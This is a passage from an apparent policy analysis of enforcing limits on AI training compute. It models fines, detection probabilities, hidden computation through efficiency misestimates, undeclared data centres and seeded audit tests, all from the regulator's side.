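Better audits can't make up for a cap this low. With one random audit a year and no useful logs, the fine would have to be $150 million to deter an illegal run. A maximum of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, would allow a fine of $300 million for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. A detection chance of 0.25 would then be enough if the company also lost its gain from the run. A legislature could also count each day of an illegal run as a separate violation, so that a company could be fined up to about $180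 million for a six-month run under the Californian cap.

### How much computation an honest-looking account can hide

By Shavit's estimate of chip speed, an operator with about 31,400 H100 chips can perform 10²⁷ FLOP a year. One percent of that is 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If inspectors can measure the site's total computation only to within 1 percent, they could miss the training of a model of that size.

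The formula used for material accounts at plutonium plants gives the chance of detecting a hidden run. If the 1 percent is treated as a standard deviation and the chance of a false alarm is set at 5 percent, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would set off the alarm about 26 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the run would have to be 3.3 times as large, or the standard deviation would have to fall to 0.3 percent.

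Even 1 percent may be optimistic, since Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that training speed for its Llama 3 model varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. They describe a bigger source of error in comparing declared work with hours of chip use, because inspectors have to assume what share of a chip's theoretical top speed the operator achieved. Chips never reach that speed, and about 50 percent of it is common in training.

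Suppose inspectors assume that an operator's chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed, but they secretly achieve 50 percent. The operator can finish its declared work in four-fifths of the time and use the rest for undeclared work. At a site that performs 10²⁷ FLOP a year, that leaves 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20 times the EU threshold. If inspectors assume 50 percent and an honest operator achieves only 40 percent, a fifth of its chip hours appear unaccounted for.

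Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that cheaters can't hide computation behind a low estimate, and help honest operators reach that efficiency. Inspectors could also compare power readings with the pattern they expect from the declared work, since making the work more efficient might change the pattern. Both ideas need testing against operators who want to cheat. Until then, a model of permits should include an amount of computation that each site can hide, which grows with the size of the site.

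### The violator picks the weakest check

Suppose a regulator estimates a 0.9 chance of detecting overuse at a declared site within six months, 0.6 for a misreported run and 0.12 for an undeclared site. If a firm gains $100 million from a violation and loses that gain if caught, a fine of about $85 million would seem enough to deter it, based on the average chance of 0.54.

A firm that knows these chances will build the undeclared site. It expects to keep $100 million 88 percent of the time and to pay $85 million otherwise, for an average profit of about $78 million. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the lowest chance of detection on any route as the detection probability of the whole system. The fine would have to be about $733 million to deter the firm from building the undeclared site.

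They add three qualifications. One route may cost more than another, and in this example the hidden site stops being worthwhile if secrecy adds more than $78 million to the firm's costs. Splitting a violation across several routes may raise or lower the chance of detection. Firms act on what they believe about detection, so a regulator may deter some firms by keeping its weak points secret.

The rule applies to alternative routes, while independent checks on the same route still combine to raise the chance of detection. This affects where a regulator should spend its money. Raising the chance of detecting overuse from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't help catch a firm that plans to use a hidden site. Informants can report on any route, and an independent 0.3 chance of a tip would raise the chance of detection at the hidden site from 0.12 to 0.38. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send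 staff to private meetings with inspectors, so that an informant doesn't stand out. They say it is unclear how well this would work, since a company could tell only a few loyal employees about the violation.

### Borrowed figures as starting points

A regulator has to set its first audit budget before it has any violations of its own to study. Without borrowed figures, it has to guess, and a guess can easily be worse than a range from Gujarat or the nuclear cases. A borrowed range can at least rule out some plans. For example, a permit scheme that works only if inspectors find hidden sites within six months conflicts with what is known about hidden nuclear programmes.

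Borrowed figures do the least harm when a regulator gives them little weight and then tests them. Suppose it starts with a per-audit detection rate of 0.6 and treats this as equal to the evidence from ten audits. It then plants 20 violations, and its auditors find eight. The new estimate is

(6 + 8)/(10 + 20) ≈ 0.47

If it had given the borrowed figure the weight of 100 audits, the estimate would still be 0.57 after the same disappointing test.

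Ordinary audits wouldn't correct the figure in this way, because they don't show how many violations they missed. A wrong starting value can therefore stay in use for years unless the regulator runs seeded tests or repeat audits.

The case against borrowing numbers from other enforcement regimes is that those regimes differ from AI in the ways that matter most. Gujarat's textile plants didn't have teams of engineers who could study the audit, and a government that hides a centrifuge plant has different resources from a company that hides a data centre. The ranges are also wide enough for an advocate to find a figure that supports nearly any conclusion. And people tend to drop a number's conditions when they reuse it elsewhere, as they did with the 90 percent target.

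Borrowed figures are reasonable for exploring which schemes could work, but too weak to set a fine or to support a claim that a treaty would catch a given share of violations. The per-audit rates from Gujarat are a better starting point than the nuclear targets because they were measured against a second reading. The detection hazard for undeclared sites is the hardest figure to replace with a measured one, because a regulator can test its inspectors much more easily by planting a false log entry than by building a secret data centre.

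### Which inputs change the result most

Changing one input at a time in the six-month example shows which inputs need to be set most carefully. The last two rows replace the audits with the hazard for an undeclared site.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection | Smallest fine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 1.5G |
| Per-audit detection rate of 0.86 | 0.43 | 1.3G |
| Per-audit detection rate of 0.35 | 0.18 | 4.7G |
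| Run lasts three months | 0.20 | 4G |
| Reliable logs for two years | 0.80 | 0.25G |
| Firm keeps its gain | 0.40 | 2.5G |
| Undeclared site, hazard of 0.46 a year | 0.21 | 3.9G |
| Undeclared site, hazard of 0.05 a year | 0.02 | 40G |

Whether a firm can use an undeclared site matters most, and uncertainty about this alone changes the fine by a factor of ten. The next most important factors are the length of the run and whether audits detect a third of violations or most of them. Faster chips shorten a run of a given size, so even a well-measured audit programme will catch fewer runs in progress unless audits become more frequent. Gan's model is sensitive to the same trend, since compute growth and the cost of monitoring have the largest effect on how long the agreement lasts.

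The gain from cheating matters as much as any detection figure, but modellers usually just assume a value for it. If the regulator sets the fine at 1.5 times its estimate of that gain and the true gain is ten times larger than the estimate, the chance of detection has to rise from 0.4 to 0.87 to deter the firm. False alarms don't enter the penalty formula, but they determine how many audits a fixed budget can pay for.
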